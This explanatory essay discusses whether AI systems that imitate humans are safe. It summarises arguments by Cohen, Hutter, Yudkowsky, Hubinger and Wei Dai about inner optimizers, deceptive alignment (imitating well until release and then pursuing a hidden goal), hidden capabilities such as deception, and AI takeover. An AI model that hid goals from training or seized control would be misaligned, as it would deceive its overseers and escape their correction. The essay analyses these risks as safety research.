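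Another version of the argument doesn't involve other universes. A full model of a human brain is very long, so a predictor that favors short models gives it little weight at first, even if realizability holds. A shorter model might be a clever reasoner that works out what the human will do from what it knows about the rest of the world. This model could outweigh the full brain model for a long time. Something similar might happen in neural networks, since their training may also favor simple solutions. Whether this is dangerous depends on the reasoner's goals and on what it thinks its choices affect.

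### What a planning routine controls

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system may have to decide what to think about in order to predict well, and that it would make these decisions to make its prediction accurate. He reasoned that complete control over humanity makes most goals easier to achieve, so the part of the system that directs its attention would try to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter replied that the next prediction is a short-term goal, which gives much less reason to seize power than a long-term one. They also asked how this part of the system, which they called a subagent, would model its own choices. It could model them as steps in a computation that ends with a prediction, or as changes to a physical computer on Earth, which might leak signals to its surroundings. The first model is simpler, and it explains every effect the subagent has seen its choices have.

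The difference remains even if the subagent knows a great deal about Earth. To compare possible actions, it needs a rule for where each one would enter its picture of the world, and it can't get that rule from physics alone. It would have no evidence that its choices could affect anything outside until someone exploited a hardware leak for the first time. This reply assumes that the subagent learns about its situation only from the effects of its choices, though it doesn't require accurate prediction. An imitator trained on text about computers and AI would also have that text to learn from. The text might make the second model much easier to find, though it wouldn't make it shorter than the first.

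In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning, the ability to do such reasoning is somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter considered the further claim that this routine would discover the value of controlling people, and would take control. They thought this claim skipped the step between making a plan and carrying it out. A planning routine receives a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes, the plan might involve sending emails and making payments from a bank account, but it has no effect outside the computer's memory until something executes those keystrokes.

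The imitator uses the plan to predict what a person would type. If developers connect it to a mail program, it will send the emails the person would have sent. The reply therefore explains why a planning routine doesn't acquire goals just by being part of the network, but it doesn't rule out another part of the network giving the routine a different goal.

In Branwen's story, a model takes its own recent text to be the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter thought this wouldn't happen by default, though a user could set it up on purpose. Even then, they argued, the imitator would write what a human author would, and a human author can describe a fictional takeover but doesn't know a plan that would work in the real world. This reply assumes that the imitator writes no better than a person.

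### Good behavior until release

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more strategic kind of inner optimizer and called its behavior deceptive alignment. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, the optimizer has learned that it is part of a network in training and that bad predictions will change its parameters. It therefore imitates the human well until developers release the network, then pursues its own goal. During training, this network is as accurate as one without a hidden goal.

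The 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and supported the claim with examples from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter mainly objected to people treating the paper as evidence about every kind of training. They also doubted that an optimizer inside an imitator would hold the necessary beliefs, which are that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs affect its own parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. The optimizer exists only because it helps with the current prediction, and for that purpose it can treat each computation as a complete world that ends when the network gives its answer.

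Their second reply is that the optimizer would have almost no way to protect itself from being changed by training. Some part of the network has to predict the human, and the optimizer's only useful contribution during training is to approve that prediction. Since it always approves, training should replace it with a fixed "yes" or use its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. If the optimizer refused to approve the prediction, the network would become less accurate, and training would change it further.

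A similar loss could occur in a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If engineers stop training it on audio, it will get worse at recognizing the artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures.

Cohen and Hutter admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and designs that use the same parameters for several purposes complicate it. The pressure from prediction errors also weakens as the errors disappear, so near-perfect prediction, which helps the reply to Krueger, may weaken this argument. Cohen had suggested favoring models that run fast or use little memory, which could make up for the lost pressure, because an optimizer that only approves someone else's predictions wastes both time and memory.

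### More ability inside than comes out

Even a network with no hidden aims may be more capable than the person it copies, because predicting someone's mistakes can take more skill than making them. Suppose a child subtracts correctly in 60% of sums. In the other 40%, she forgets to borrow and takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 52 − 17, she answers 35 six times in ten and 45 four times in ten. A perfect imitator does the same, so it would score 60% on a test. But to assign the correct probabilities to the answers for every new sum, it has to work out both answers each time, so it can subtract without error.

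Predicting text can also require a skill that its writer never used. A textbook author multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97." A model that has seen only the first five words has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest with confidence. If it can't, it will spread probability over many numbers and lose a little accuracy. Training therefore somewhat favors such skills but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn them.

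A latent capability is an ability that a model has but doesn't show while it reproduces human-level behavior. The possibility of latent capabilities undermines the assumption that a copy can't be much cleverer than the original. For example, an overseer who watches a model imitate a child's ordinary subtraction mistakes would learn nothing about how well the model can subtract.

It also means that a small amount of further training could have a large effect. Suppose developers give the imitator a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and use the usual penalty for departing from the copy, with its weight β set to 0.1. Under the best policy, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to more than 99.99%, although the departure from the copy is only about half a nat and the imitator hasn't had to learn any arithmetic. This is an improvement for subtraction, but if the latent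 ability were in deceiving people, a flawed reward could bring it out with an equally small departure.

Hidden ability doesn't by itself break the copycat's guarantee about actions. As long as the imitator remains accurate, it still answers 45 four times in ten, and its work is no better than the child's. Having an ability also doesn't give the imitator a reason to use it, as Cohen and Hutter explain in their reply about planning routines. But hidden ability would make a failure of imitation more serious. If an imitator stopped copying a person in some unfamiliar situation, its actions might go beyond what a person can do.

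### Whether the human was safe to copy

Cohen and Hutter's positive argument starts from the observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A reader objected that this might be because nobody has been able to, in which case history doesn't show what people would do if they could. The reader thought that perhaps one person in ten or more would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if it were possible, and that imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful.

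Another reader replied that people care less about extra wealth as they get richer, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Most people also gain power gradually, and there would probably be many imitators to keep one another in check. This argument is reasonable for one copy that works at human speed in an ordinary job, but less convincing for a developer who runs a million fast copies of one person, since nobody has ever been in that position. The objection does little to weaken Cohen and Hutter's other premise, because very few people would want everyone else to die, however much power they had. But a copy of someone who would become a tyrant could also become one.

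Wei Dai, who discussed imitation with Cohen at length, worried about situations stranger than having great power. A copy might realize that its childhood memories describe events it never experienced, or it might be managing a group of other copies and conclude that it is one too. Real people might panic or behave dangerously in these situations, and an accurate copy would do the same. The copy might also be inaccurate here and do something else, since its training would contain no examples of people who had discovered they were software.

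Cohen proposed copying households of well-adjusted people who take turns at a computer, with time off to rest. He found it useful to ask what the real people would do if the system called them in to choose the next action. If they wouldn't try to take over the world, an accurate copy shouldn't either. He took Dai's concerns seriously but thought them minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI. He didn't expect strange circumstances to turn such people into killers.

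Cohen also thought the operators could keep the copies under control. They could reward or punish a copy using almost no resources, by changing what it seemed to experience, and they would control all the information it received. He described this as a dictator's dream. He acknowledged that the copies might be conscious and feel imprisoned, which would itself be close to a catastrophe, though he hoped that carefully designed training data could prevent this. Dai replied that people have historically had no very robust way to maintain such a power structure, and that running one could corrupt the values of the real people in charge. The people who control the copies therefore need to be trustworthy, as well as the person being copied.

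### Whether safe copies would arrive in time

Cohen was interested in human copies partly as a way to prevent the creation of dangerous AI. A careful developer might run large numbers of them, at much faster than human speed, to police what others build. This would work only if accurate copies were developed soon enough.

Dai doubted that they would. Besides his point that an agent can ignore human details irrelevant to its goals, he argued that a copy accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than an agent that is merely capable. Developers could find a capable agent with a crude method and a lot of computing power, and the agent would then learn about people by itself. To make a safe copy, they would have to hit the smaller target directly with the crude method, using expensive data that only people can supply.

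Cohen replied that developers could first use the crude method to find a good general predictor, then have that predictor learn about people. Dai asked how anyone could know that a predictor too convoluted to understand would handle new situations as a human does. Cohen agreed that nobody should trust a predictor that emerged from something like simulated evolution. He considered supervised learning less risky, because its outputs have to match the data. Dai pointed out that messy methods had so far outperformed careful designs with guarantees, which was one reason he was pessimistic about AI safety in general.

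Dai and Cohen also disagreed about values. Dai thought a safe copy had to get people's values right, whereas a dangerous agent needs to know little more about them than that people will oppose it. Cohen thought moderate errors were tolerable, because a model of a person would have to be extremely wrong to be completely indifferent to human life. He added that a copy that knew how its values differed from a real person's would have to contain a model of that person. That model alone would be simpler and more accurate than the copy, so training should favor it.

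Cohen compared how long a careful project would need to train an imitator with how long the most advanced reckless project would need to train an agent that could take over the world. He argued that the agent should take longer to train because it has to predict people and then do something more. If the careful project has ten times as much computing power, it should have its imitator in at most a tenth of the time the reckless project needs for its agent. This depends on his claim, which Dai disputed, that the agent would need a model of people as good as the imitator's.

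A head start may not be enough for the careful project. By Cohen's simplest estimate, the number of copies it could run would roughly equal its advantage in computing power, so ten times the power would allow about ten copies. He thought one monitor for every ten people might be enough to police the world, which would take about 700 million copies. Starting from ten, the number would have to double about 26 times. Cohen hoped the copies could earn money to buy more computers, and that the computing power used for training could later run more copies. Dai answered that the reckless project could start doubling earlier by using agents for jobs that don't require a detailed model of people, and Cohen conceded the point. Dai remained skeptical but thought the approach might deserve a place among several others.

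Cohen and Dai pictured separate projects, one building imitators and the other building agents. The language models that Cohen and colleagues described combine the two. Developers do build the imitator first, but they then use it, with whatever latent capabilities it has, as the starting point for an agent.
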